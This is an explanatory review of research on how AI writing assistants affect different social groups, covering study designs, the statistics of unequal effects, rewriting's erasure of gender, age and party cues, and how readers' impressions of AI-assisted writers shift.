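# Who gains and who loses when people write with AI: gender, age, politics, language and class

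## What AI-mediated communication is, and how to tell whether a group gains or loses

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system suggests, changes or writes part of a message on the sender's behalf. Examples include an email program that offers a ready-made reply and a chatbot that turns a few notes into a cover letter. The practice is now common. OpenAI reported in *From asking to doing* (2026) that its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users and that writing was among the leading uses. Help that benefits people on average may not serve women and men, older and younger people, or native and non-native speakers equally well, and differences between groups are harder to establish than the average effect.

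*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), the paper that set out the field's research agenda, defines its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. Because there must be a person at each end, a conversation with Apple's Siri doesn't count, but a bot that a political candidate uses to talk with thousands of voters does. The agent must also work on the messages themselves. Hancock and colleagues left out the algorithms that rank a Facebook feed or filter email, because including them would make the concept too broad to guide research.

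The paper predates ChatGPT, and its examples include autocorrect, grammar checkers and the short replies that Gmail offers under an email. Its definition still works well because it depends on what the agent does, not on how the agent reasons. However, it doesn't cover the newer habit of asking an AI for advice and then writing the message alone. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI whether to apologise after an argument or stand by their opinion. The advice may determine what the other person reads, but none of the words come from the AI, so a researcher who compares wording would probably miss its influence.

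### Three kinds of help

Hancock and colleagues sort tools along several dimensions, including the medium, the goal and whether the tool serves the sender or the receiver. The useful ones for written messages are magnitude (how much of the message the AI changes) and autonomy (how much it does without the sender's supervision). A writing assistant is a language model that completes, rewrites or drafts a person's text, and these three kinds of help differ in both magnitude and autonomy.

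Inline suggestions are words or sentences that the assistant offers while the person types. The writer keeps the most control with this kind of help, because they decide whether to accept each suggestion. Even rejected suggestions may influence the writer. Gmail's three suggested replies show the sender particular words and ideas even if the sender picks none of them, and early versions of such replies tended to be cheerful ("sounds great!").

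Rewriting starts from a finished text. It runs from fixing the spelling to recasting every sentence, and it seems to be the commonest kind. According to the United Nations University (UNU), in *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two-thirds of writing requests to the chatbot involve text that the user supplied, for editing, critique or translation. (Not all of that text is on its way to another person.)

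When people draft from notes, they supply bullet points, or just a position, and the model writes the rest. In one study, this changed readers' impressions of the text and its writer more than when the model reworked a paragraph the person had already written. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs of political opinion and then edit an AI version of each until it reflected their view. Separate readers rated both versions on 20 hundred-point scales, such as how clear the text was and how confident its writer seemed. The two versions' ratings differed by an average of 10.5 points when the model had received only a number for the writer's agreement, and by barely less, 10.2, when it had received the writer's reasons as bullet points. The difference fell to 6.0 when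 the model had a full paragraph to "improve" and to 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite".

The kind of help also determines what a researcher can compare. If AI rewrites a text, the researcher can compare the result with the original. If AI drafts it, there is no original to compare unless the writer is also asked to compose a version unaided, as Röttger and colleagues did. Inline suggestions shape the text as it is written, so researchers have to compare it with another text or another writer.

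### Where a group can gain or lose

A group can gain or lose at six points between the decision to use an assistant and the reader's response. The first is access. *Do Popular AI Communication Tools Favor the Privileged?* (2022), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes an early survey of 519 American adults about tools such as voice assistants, autocorrect and translation. Hancock's team found that a lack of devices or internet access, age, the way a person speaks and unfamiliarity with the tools were all barriers to use. Patterns of use have since changed. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), people with typically feminine names now make up over half of ChatGPT use.

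Even among people who have access to an AI writing tool, it may work less well for some groups, so that they must do more to get the same benefit. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) calls this quality-of-service harm. For example, someone whose assistant keeps replacing a regional idiom that needed no correction has to spend extra time putting it back.

An assistant may also strengthen or remove identity cues in the text, which are features such as pronoun use or emotion words that are statistically linked to a trait of the author. Hancock and colleagues gave an example from before chatbots were widely used, a browser extension called Just Not Sorry. It flagged phrases like "I think" and "sorry" in emails on the ground that they weaken the message. Its makers aimed it at women, and Hancock and colleagues worried that it would make brasher language the "right"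 way to write. The extension applied the same rule to everybody and affected people unequally only because some hedge more than others.

In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers who didn't know that AI was involved thought the AI-assisted writers were more confident and better educated. This is a distortion, meaning a systematic difference between how a writer comes across with AI and without it.

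Fifth, a reader who suspects AI use may judge the same text differently. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) divides most experiments on AI in interpersonal communication into two strands, one on how recipients judge a sender once they know about the AI and one on how the AI changes what the sender writes. A polished paragraph that impresses an unsuspecting reader can therefore make a suspicious one think less of the writer. The suspicion need not be correct, and Kadoma and colleagues define perceptual harm as the unequal treatment of social groups that results from appearing to use AI, whether or not anyone did.

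The last stage, in some cases, is a decision about a job, a contract or a university place. Kadoma and colleagues measured suspicion, judged quality and hiring separately because results can differ across the three. Readers might more often suspect men of using AI but mark women's writing down further when they suspect it. A loss at one stage doesn't prove a loss at the next, and much confusion in this area comes from treating a change in wording as a change in someone's prospects.

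### The measure

Take a group *g* and an outcome *Y*, such as the average rating that readers give. The effect of AI assistance on the group is the outcome with AI minus the outcome without it:

$$E_g = Y_g(\text{with AI}) - Y_g(\text{without AI})$$

The unequal effect is the difference between two such effects, $E_B - E_A$. Statisticians call it an interaction.

An average effect over all writers doesn't show how the effect differs between groups. If the average gain is 14 points across two groups of the same size, each group may have gained 14, or one may have gained 28 and the other nothing, or one may have gained 30 while the other lost 2.

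In an invented example, readers rate texts out of 100. Without AI, group A's texts average 60 and group B's average 50. With AI, the averages are 70 and 68. Half of group A uses the assistant, but only a fifth of group B does.

| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI | Effect | Share using AI | Mean of whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 70 | +10 | 50% | 65 |
| Group B | 50 | 68 | +18 | 20% | 53.6 |
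| Gap (A minus B) | 10 | 2 | −8 | | 11.4 |

The unequal effect is 8 points in favour of group B, so the gap among users shrinks from 10 to 2. But the gap between the two groups as a whole grows from 10 to 11.4. An assistant can therefore narrow the gap among the people who use it while widening it in the population, and Röttger and colleagues raise this worry about unequal access. In general, the change in the gap is the effect on group A times the share of group A that uses the assistant, minus the same product for group B. If half of group A uses the assistant, the gap narrows only when more than about 28% of group B uses it too.

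The arithmetic depends on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the users in each group are typical of the group, when they may well be its stronger or weaker writers. The second is that the ratings non-users receive stay the same. Hancock and colleagues pointed out that suggestions at Gmail's scale could shift expectations even for people who never use them, and a reader used to polished email may think less of unpolished email.

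Which group gains more can also depend on the scale used. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises one group's chance of an offer from 50% to 60% and another's from 5% to 8%. The first group gains more in percentage points, 10 against 3. The second gains more in odds ratios (the odds with AI divided by the odds without), 1.65 against 1.5. Both scales are valid, so a claim that AI "helps group B more" is incomplete without the scale. A higher number is also not always a gain. For example, most of the writers in the British study did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme.

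Unequal effects are also expensive to detect. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) contains the derivation. Let *N* people take part, half of them with AI and half without, with both groups equally large and equally split, and let σ be the spread of individual scores. The average effect compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is

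$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The unequal effect compares four quarters. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

That error is twice as large, and halving it takes four times as many people because chance error falls only with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a difference in effect between groups that is as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times the sample. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times the sample, which is where Gelman's title comes from.

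Many studies are therefore too small to reliably detect the unequal effects they test for. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its overall effect had only a 29% chance of detecting a difference between groups' effects that was just as large. For a difference half as large, Gelman puts the chance at 10%, and the estimates that reach statistical significance are then more than three times too big on average. The required sample is even larger when one group is small. If *p* is one group's share of the sample, the factor of four becomes 1/(*p*(1−*p*)), so a study in which a tenth of the writers are non-native speakers needs about eleven times the sample instead of four times.

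To find out whether AI helps one group more than another, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. Testing each group separately can mislead them. If the effect is 5 points for women and 3 for men (invented figures again), each with a standard error of 2, only the effect on women is statistically significant, and researchers might report that AI helped women "but not men". But the difference between the effects is 2 points with a standard error of about 2.8, which is too imprecise to show that AI helped women more. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, a report on medical research, reports that separate tests often suggest the wrong kind of difference between groups.

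### What each design can show

The most direct design compares the same text before and after rewriting. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained a program to recognise 50 bloggers by their writing. It identified the right author for 81.5% of new posts. After a language model rewrote those posts for clarity and professionalism, accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 2% for guessing. A conventional grammar corrector lowered accuracy by only 15 percentage points, compared with 66.5 for the language model's heavier rewrite. Because the author, topic and occasion stayed the same, the rewriting must have caused the drop. The design can't show whether people would notice the change, because a program identified the authors. It also can't show whether the bloggers would have sent the new version. Röttger and colleagues partly addressed these limits by using human readers and letting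 writers edit, but their writers still had no choice about receiving an AI paragraph.

To measure the broader effect of access to AI, researchers randomly give an assistant to some people and not others, then compare the results. The measured effect includes everything people do with the tool, including ignoring it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a recent experiment of this kind. Without AI, more educated participants scored 0.503 standard deviations higher on writing than less educated ones (a standard deviation is the usual spread of scores). The assistant raised the less educated group's writing by 0.382 standard deviations more, which left a gap of 0.122. This is strong evidence that the assistant helped less educated participants more, but it is unclear whether a gap remained. The experiment could not distinguish 0.122 from zero, which does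 not mean the gap was zero.

Neither of these designs shows who takes up the tool when nobody hands it out. In the invented example, they can recover the fall from 10 to 2 but not the rise to 11.4. Measuring uptake requires field data, which are records of what people wrote and what became of it. Such data reflect real stakes and real uptake but leave the cause in doubt. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) estimated how heavily scientific papers relied on AI writing and related this to each paper's "disruption", roughly the extent to which later work cites it in place of what came before. The relation differed slightly between English-speaking and other countries in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By 2023 and 2024 the difference was too small to tell from zero. If the 2021 pattern had appeared in later data, with no earlier data for comparison, a reader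 might easily have attributed it to AI. The grouping is also rough because it uses the country of the first author's institution, so a Korean chemist in Toronto counts as English-speaking.

In all three designs, researchers can randomly assign the assistant but not the writer's age, schooling or first language. If the effect differs between older and younger writers, for example, the cause may be what they write about or how much practice they have had. Experiments on readers avoid this problem because researchers can vary the group a reader believes the writer belongs to. Kadoma and colleagues did this by putting different names and photographs on the profiles of fictional freelancers.

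Most studies in this field tested models older than those in use in December 2026. Röttger and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o in June 2025 as the state of the art in widely available assistants. Malik and Awan relied mainly on a small version of the open model Qwen2.5, with checks on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash. The sizes of the effects on text and readers are therefore in doubt, as are findings about what a model fails to do. When Malik and Awan told the assistant to preserve the author's voice, most of the deeper signs of authorship still disappeared, but a newer model might follow the instruction better. The direction of the effects is somewhat more certain. In Röttger and colleagues' British study, all three models shifted readers' impressions the same way on 18 of the 20 scales, and the researchers expect the pattern to last because writers preferred the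 distorted text. That is a reasonable guess, but three models of one generation are weak evidence about the next. The age of the models matters much less for findings that don't depend on a model's output, such as whether readers grow more suspicious of an identical press release when the name at the top is foreign.

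## Measuring how rewriting changes the signs of gender, age and political affiliation in a text

A language model can change the identity cues in a text without changing its subject. For example, an assistant might rewrite "I'm scared we'll lose the school" as "There is a significant risk of the school closing". The message is much the same, but the new version drops two pronouns, two contractions and the word "scared". Psychologists have found small average differences between women and men, and between younger and older people, in how often they use such words.

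In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined more than 880,000 texts. They tested whether AI makes texts by different writers more alike, an effect called homogenisation, and whether a program can still predict an author's traits after AI has rewritten the text. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2026.

Texts can become more alike without becoming any harder to sort by the author's gender. For a single cue, such as how often people use words about family and friends, what matters is the gap between two groups relative to the spread among individuals:

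$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s}$$

Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by *s*, the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If rewriting halves both the difference and the standard deviation, the texts become more alike, but *d* stays the same and the cue reveals gender as well as before. So evidence of homogenisation doesn't show that the signs of gender or age have disappeared.

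### Writing before and after ChatGPT

For evidence from everyday use, Sourati and colleagues collected 318,490 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from Patch.com and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv. The texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, except the news articles, which end in November 2023. The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, including the variety of its vocabulary, the number of words that occur only once and the distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated how much these scores varied among texts from the same month.

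The variance declined more steeply on all three platforms after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On Reddit there was no clear trend before the release and a decline after it. On arXiv the variance was already falling, and the decline became almost three times as steep. On Patch the variance dropped sharply at the release, and the later decline was only just statistically significant (*p* = .049). Local reporters seem unlikely to have adopted ChatGPT fast enough to cause an immediate drop, so something else may have changed at Patch.

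The researchers also used a detector to estimate the monthly share of AI-written texts and tested whether this share helped to predict later changes in variance. It did on arXiv (*p* = .036) and Reddit (*p* = .002) but not on Patch (*p* = .114). The Reddit result is weaker than it looks because the test used the previous 20 months of both series and so had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. A model with so many coefficients and so little data can easily fit noise.

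In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. A measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9% from the 2021–2023 editions to the 2024–2026 editions, which they took as evidence against the claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity.

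Both findings can be right, though, because the two teams measured different things. The CHI figure describes the variety of words within a typical paper, while Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differ from one another. They also found that average complexity scores rose after ChatGPT's release as the variance fell, which is what would happen if many writers moved towards the same rich vocabulary.

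Kosch and colleagues used one measure that compares papers directly, the share of four-word sequences that appear in at least two papers from the same year. It averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. This is weak evidence of convergence, and AI explains the timing poorly. The rise began in 2021, but CHI 2024 was the first edition whose authors could have used ChatGPT for their submissions.

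The style of CHI papers did change. Using only function words such as "of" and "into", a program could distinguish papers published before 2024 from later ones with a score of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. With the dividing line at 2014, the score was only 0.581. Authors' references to themselves, such as "we" and "our", fell from 177 to 153 per 10,000 words. But Kosch and colleagues dated the break in word length to 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT could have had an effect. CHI abolished its page limit in 2021, and it has since gained many new authors and shifted towards research on AI.

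Field data therefore don't establish how much of the change AI caused. They also don't show whether the change differed between groups, because neither team compared trends for women and men, or for older and younger authors.

### The same texts, rewritten

Controlled rewriting removes most of these doubts about the cause, because the author and topic stay the same. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. In one prompt, they asked the model only to rephrase the text. In another, they asked for the best syntax and grammar, plus any other necessary revisions.

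The variance of the complexity scores fell significantly, by about a fifth to a half, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and platform. Ten other prompts, which asked GPT-3.5 for qualities such as clarity, conciseness or a more natural style, mostly had the same effect. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, and GPT-3.5 left the variance of a set of student essays almost unchanged under both of the main prompts.

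The models seem to have kept the meaning. 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 on a computed measure of similarity, where 1 is the maximum. In a much smaller human check, four of the researchers compared 20 pairs of texts and found only minor differences.

Those three models are now old, but newer ones have the same tendency. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while vocabulary variety rose by 53%. The stories also became more alike. Of a wider set of 58 features, Claude reduced the variance of 78%, Gemini 74% and GPT-5.4 60%. These findings reconcile the CHI results with those of Sourati and colleagues, because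 they show that rewriting can increase variety within each text while reducing the differences between texts.

Asking the model to preserve the author's voice made the average shift 32% smaller, but the shift in first-person pronouns shrank by only about 10 to 15%. According to van Nuenen, the instruction may work better at stopping a model from adding flourishes than from removing things. If so, it would protect identity cues less well, since many of them are small words that models tend to cut.

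The models also changed some kinds of story more than others. The effect on contractions was large for transcribed oral histories (*d* = −1.15), medium for Reddit posts (−0.53) and close to zero for written recollections (−0.11), so the writing closest to speech changed most. If one group writes more informally than another, the same assistant would probably change that group's texts more. Van Nuenen compared models, prompts and types of story, so the study can't show whether this happens. A direct test needs writers from known groups, as in an experiment with Indian and American writers.

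### Guessing the author's traits

Sourati and colleagues needed texts by people whose gender, age and political affiliation were already known, and their only source was speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. The speech archive runs from the 43rd Congress, which first met in 1873, to the 114th, which ended in 2017. They took each member's longest speeches, up to about 4,000 words in all, and balanced the sample between women and men, Republicans and Democrats, and four age groups (27–40, 41–55, 56–70 and over 70). For psychological traits, they used texts by students (personality), 57 online workers (empathy) and Facebook users (moral values).

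The team then trained classifiers, programs that learn to predict a label from examples. Some used word frequencies and others used numerical representations of meaning. The team trained each classifier on some members' original speeches and tested it on other members' speeches, using both the originals and versions rewritten by a language model.

Performance is given as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the label "woman", precision (*P*) is the share of texts with that label that women really wrote, and recall (*R*) is the share of women's texts that received the label:

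$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers averaged this score over the labels. A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when there are two labels but only about 0.25 for the four age groups, so equal falls in F1 don't mean equal losses. A fairer comparison is the share of the above-chance score that rewriting removed:

$$L = \frac{F_{\text{original}} - F_{\text{rewritten}}}{F_{\text{original}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

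The last column of the table applies this formula to the scores that Sourati and colleagues reported.

| Trait | Authors | F1, original | F1, rewritten | Random baseline | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Members of Congress | .351 | .260 | .244 | 85% |
| Political affiliation | Members of Congress | .664 | .591 | .490 | 42% |
| Gender | Members of Congress | .694 | .623 | .495 | 36% |
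| Moral values | Facebook users | .640 | .578 | .521 | 52% |
| Empathy | Online workers | .657 | .603 | .541 | 47% |
| Personality | Students | .658 | .602 | .514 | 39% |

The classifiers lost nearly all of their ability to tell age, which was weak to begin with. They kept nearly two-thirds of their above-chance score for gender, so a program could still guess a politician's gender from a polished speech much better than chance.

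The statistical tests behind these falls treat each training run of a classifier as a separate observation. The 1,372 runs for gender all reused the same 710 people, so the tiny *p*-values make the results look more certain for other speakers than they are. The researchers also kept only classifiers that beat chance on the original texts. Some would have done so partly by luck, which would only partly carry over to a new version of the text, so scores might have fallen somewhat even if rewriting had removed nothing. This problem was probably worst for age, where only 805 runs remained.

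In *Secret Keepers*, an earlier version of the work, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) described much the same results in milder terms. They reported that rewriting slightly reduced predictive power and that significant declines were infrequent. They tested each combination of classifier, model and prompt separately, and for gender only 31% of the classifiers became significantly worse. The two descriptions give very different impressions but don't conflict, because a modest average fall can be real even when most single comparisons are too noisy to detect it.

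The later paper isn't an independent replication either. Its F1 scores for age and gender match those in *Secret Keepers* to the third decimal place, even though *Secret Keepers* used Llama 2 and the later paper reports using Llama 3. Averages over different models would be unlikely to match so closely, so both sets of figures probably come from the same runs.

### Towards older, male and Democrat

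Sourati and colleagues counted how often rewriting turned a classifier's correct guess into a wrong one in each direction. After rewriting, classifiers mistook Republicans for Democrats (*d* = 1.35), younger members for older ones (*d* = 1.09) and women for men (*d* = 0.37) more often than the reverse. This is the closest the study comes to finding that rewriting affects groups unequally.

The effect sizes compare counts of switches across training runs. A *d* of 1.35 therefore means that the imbalance between the two directions was large compared with its variation from one run to the next, not that a typical Republican's speech moved 1.35 standard deviations towards the Democrats. The gender result also depended on the model. In *Secret Keepers*, GPT-3.5 and Gemini produced more switches from female to male than from male to female, while Llama 2 produced about as many in each direction.

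Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewritten texts often resemble the writing of older, male and politically liberal people. That may be true, but the classifiers can't establish it alone, because they were trained only on original texts. A classifier can favour one label on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as rewritten speeches, even when readers wouldn't think a different kind of person was speaking.

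An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose every Republican uses 8 pronouns per 100 words and every Democrat uses 6. A classifier would learn a cutoff of 7 and label every speech correctly. A language model then rewrites the speeches and removes 2 pronouns per 100 words from each, so Republicans use 6 and Democrats use 4. Every speech is now below the cutoff, so the classifier labels them all "Democrat". Its average F1 score drops from 1 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. But the parties still differ by 2 pronouns per 100 words, and a new cutoff of 5 would separate them perfectly.

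A second set of classifiers, trained on rewritten speeches, would show how much information survives rewriting. A score of .694 for gender, which the original classifiers reached on original speeches, would mean that rewriting had changed the signs of gender without weakening them, while a score of only .623 would mean that the information had been lost. The published methods describe training only on original texts, so the losses of 85%, 42% and 36% are best read as upper limits on how much information rewriting destroyed.

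Van Nuenen's attempt to match rewritten stories to their originals has a similar weakness. The method picked the original with the closest style and was right for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. If a model moves every story a long way in the same direction, the closest original will often be the wrong one, even if the stories keep their positions relative to each other. Variance doesn't have this problem, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it. The evidence for homogenisation is therefore stronger than the evidence that the author's traits have become unreadable.

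Drift still matters in practice because an advertising or hiring program trained on older writing could make these errors on polished text, regardless of what human readers would conclude. The cues in these speeches may be too faint for people to notice. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, scored .494 at identifying the speaker's gender from the original speeches without any special training, which is no better than chance.

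### Which words still carry the signal

A more detailed analysis by Sourati and colleagues avoids the drift problem. They used standard dictionaries from psychology to count words in categories such as negative emotion or family, then calculated the link between each category and each trait separately for the original and the rewritten texts. If rewriting removed the same number of pronouns from everyone, the link between pronouns and party would be the same in both sets of texts.

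In the original speeches, women used more social words than men, such as "friend" and "mother" (*d* = 0.36), and more negative emotion words, such as "hurt" and "hate" (*d* = 0.25). After rewriting, the difference in social words remained, at 0.28, but the difference in negative emotion words fell to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 710 people. So rewriting seems to have removed at least some of the information about gender.

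The researchers didn't investigate why one link survived and the other faded. A plausible reason is that many social words refer to what a speech is about. To preserve the meaning of a speech about mothers, a model has to keep words like "mother", but it can easily tone down the anger.

Rewriting can also reduce the differences between speakers on one feature while increasing them on another. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches, the average pronoun score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its variance fell by more than 60%. But the variance of positive emotion words more than doubled.

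Some of the links that Sourati and colleagues list as lost barely changed. Extraverted students used slightly more pronouns, with a correlation of .064 in the original essays and .055 after rewriting, but only the first figure was statistically significant. The correlation between age and words about the future went from −.09 to −.04, which is also a small change compared with the uncertainty in each figure. Even for gender and negative emotion words, the confidence intervals before and after rewriting overlap (0.10 to 0.40 and −0.06 to 0.24). To show that rewriting weakened a link, researchers need to test the change itself.

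The same problem probably explains the strangest result in *Secret Keepers*, where some links showed up only after rewriting. One was between age and the word "we" and its variants, but the later paper found this link in the original speeches too. Since the language model knew nothing about the speakers, the simplest explanation is that the link was there all along and that small differences in the analysis moved it across the threshold for significance. The two papers also disagree about the link between gender and anxiety words, which disappeared in the earlier analysis and survived in the later one.

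### From Congress to ordinary writers

Members of Congress are unusual authors because their speeches are formal and public, and their staff often write them. Representing a party is part of their job, so signs of party are likely to be stronger in a floor speech than in an email to a landlord. None of the speakers was under 27, which leaves out many of the people who use chatbots most. Sourati and colleagues' description of their texts as mostly informal and personal fits the Facebook posts and student essays much better than the speeches.

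The long time span is another problem, because women were rare in Congress until the 1990s. A sample with equal numbers of women and men therefore probably takes its women from later decades, and the researchers mention balancing gender, party and age, but not date. A classifier could have scored well on gender by learning to recognise recent speeches. This wouldn't easily explain the shift towards "male", because a modern language model would presumably make an old speech sound more recent and so more "female". But it leaves unclear how much of the original .694 reflected gender at all.

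Ordinary messages are also far shorter than 4,000 words, so rewriting may remove their identity cues more easily. *Secret Keepers* compares shorter and longer samples for empathy, using online workers who had each written up to 72 short essays. Classifiers that saw all of an author's essays together were much less likely to get worse after rewriting than classifiers that saw one essay at a time. If the same holds for gender and age, rewriting a single email would hide more about its author than the speeches suggest.

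Researchers could use existing texts to test whether the losses found in Congress also occur among people who write to their friends. The Facebook collection that Sourati and colleagues used for moral values also includes the age and gender of its 2,691 users, who were 33 years old on average and 43% women. Researchers could train classifiers on both the original and the rewritten posts.

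## Measuring what readers conclude about a writer who used AI

A classifier's mistakes about an author matter only where someone uses the classifier. Most messages go to people, who may miss cues that a classifier uses and react to others that it doesn't. To learn how AI changes readers' impressions of writers, researchers have to show readers versions of a text written with and without AI and ask what sort of person wrote each one.

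Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, did this with the British writers described earlier. A later version of their paper adds two experiments on what readers do with their impressions and slightly revises some estimates. For example, the gain in apparent confidence rises from 7.4 points to 7.8.

### Two paragraphs by the same person

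The 1,501 writers wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words on each of three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory, and received an AI version of each paragraph to edit. They changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the AI's draft, where 1 means identical. When asked which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, writers chose the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%.

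They may have left the drafts alone because they agreed with them. When they preferred the AI version, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. But the text had little consequence for them, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might edit more carefully when a misunderstanding could harm them.

The main analysis leaves out the 16% of cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would presumably not have sent the AI version. The results held when the researchers included these cases.

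A separate group of 10,017 British adults then rated ten paragraphs each, without any hint that AI might be involved. About ten readers judged each paragraph on 29 attributes. They used the hundred-point scales for 20 of these and chose from categories for the other nine, which included the writer's likely income, age, gender and race.

### More confident, friendlier and better off

When writers used AI, readers' impressions of them changed on all 29 attributes. Ratings of informativeness rose by 23.4 points and confidence by 7.8, while anger fell by 3.7. In the first version of the paper, clarity rose by 9.0 points, optimism by 9.5 and friendliness by 4.5, while disgust fell by 3.1 and fear by 0.6.

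The ratings overlap, so the 29 changes are not separate findings. Readers who thought a writer's stance was extreme also tended to find the writer confident (a correlation of 0.60) and the paragraph clear (0.52). Some of the changes are also tiny. The study collected about 100,000 ratings per attribute, so even the 0.6-point fall in fear is highly statistically significant.

The writers' apparent background changed too, with odds ratios of 5.3 for higher education, 4.4 for higher income, 4.1 for being a native speaker of English and 1.1 for being White. The table converts these into percentages. Each column starts from a different share of readers who would put the writer in the category after reading the writer's own paragraph, and the cells give the share who would do so after reading the AI-assisted one. For education and income, the category can be anything above a cutoff, such as having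 a degree.

| Readers' guess about the writer | Odds ratio | If 20% thought so before | If 50% thought so before | If 80% thought so before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 5.3 | 57% | 84% | 95% |
| Higher income | 4.4 | 52% | 81% | 95% |
| Native English speaker | 4.1 | 51% | 80% | 94% |
| White | 1.1 | 22% | 52% | 81% |

The conversion somewhat overstates the change among readers as a whole. The researchers' model estimates the odds for a single reader, and some readers are much more likely than others to assume the writer has a degree.

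Röttger and colleagues describe the overall change as a shift towards "more privileged groups". That description fits class and language, but the effect on perceived race was very small. Readers' guesses about gender and age also changed significantly. With so many ratings, however, even a change too small to matter can be statistically significant, and neither trait is part of the privileged profile the researchers describe.

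As in the earlier example of job offers, the same odds ratio can mean different gains in percentage points. A writer whom 20% of readers took for a graduate gains 37 percentage points, while one whom 80% took for a graduate gains 15. These figures assume that the odds ratio is the same for everybody, which it probably isn't, because someone who already writes like a native speaker has little room to sound more like one.

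### The least confident writers change most

Writers who seemed unconfident when they wrote without AI gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence from using it, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6, so the gap between them shrank by 15.7 points. This narrowing of the gap between low and high ratings is called compression.

Using AI also made readers' impressions of the writers more alike, a form of homogenisation separate from similarity in wording. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5 with AI, and impressions became significantly more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes.

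The contrast between 18.3 and 2.6 may be exaggerated, for two reasons. First, the scale stops at 100, so a writer who starts at 90 can't gain 18 points. Second, there may be regression to the mean. If readers' ratings of one paragraph typically vary by 20 points, the average of ten ratings has a standard error of about 6, and some paragraphs will get a low average by chance. Ten new readers would tend to rate those paragraphs higher even if nobody had changed a word. If the same ratings are used both to sort the writers and to calculate their gains, chance inflates the gains at the bottom and shrinks them at the top.

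The fall in the standard deviation doesn't have the second problem, because nobody had to sort the writers to calculate it. The compression therefore seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

It has an obvious implication for groups. Let *x* be the rating of a writer's own paragraph and *y* the rating of the AI-assisted one. A simple model of compression is

$$y = a + bx, \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

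The writer's gain is then

$$y - x = a - (1-b)x$$

which gets smaller as *x* gets larger. If two groups follow the same line, so do their averages, and the gap between the groups shrinks to *b* times its original size. With invented figures of *a* = 40 and *b* = 0.5, a group that averages 70 unaided would rise to 75 and a group that averages 60 would rise to 70. The second group gains twice as much, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5.

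So if readers give lower ratings to the unaided writing of, say, non-native speakers, AI should help non-native speakers more. This is an inference, because the main paper doesn't report the effects separately by the writers' own gender, age, race, education or first language, and the relationship may differ between groups. Readers might give one group low ratings because of its grammar, which AI easily fixes, and another because its reasons are thin, which AI may not fix. The inference does fit the experiment described earlier, in which an assistant improved the writing of less educated participants more.

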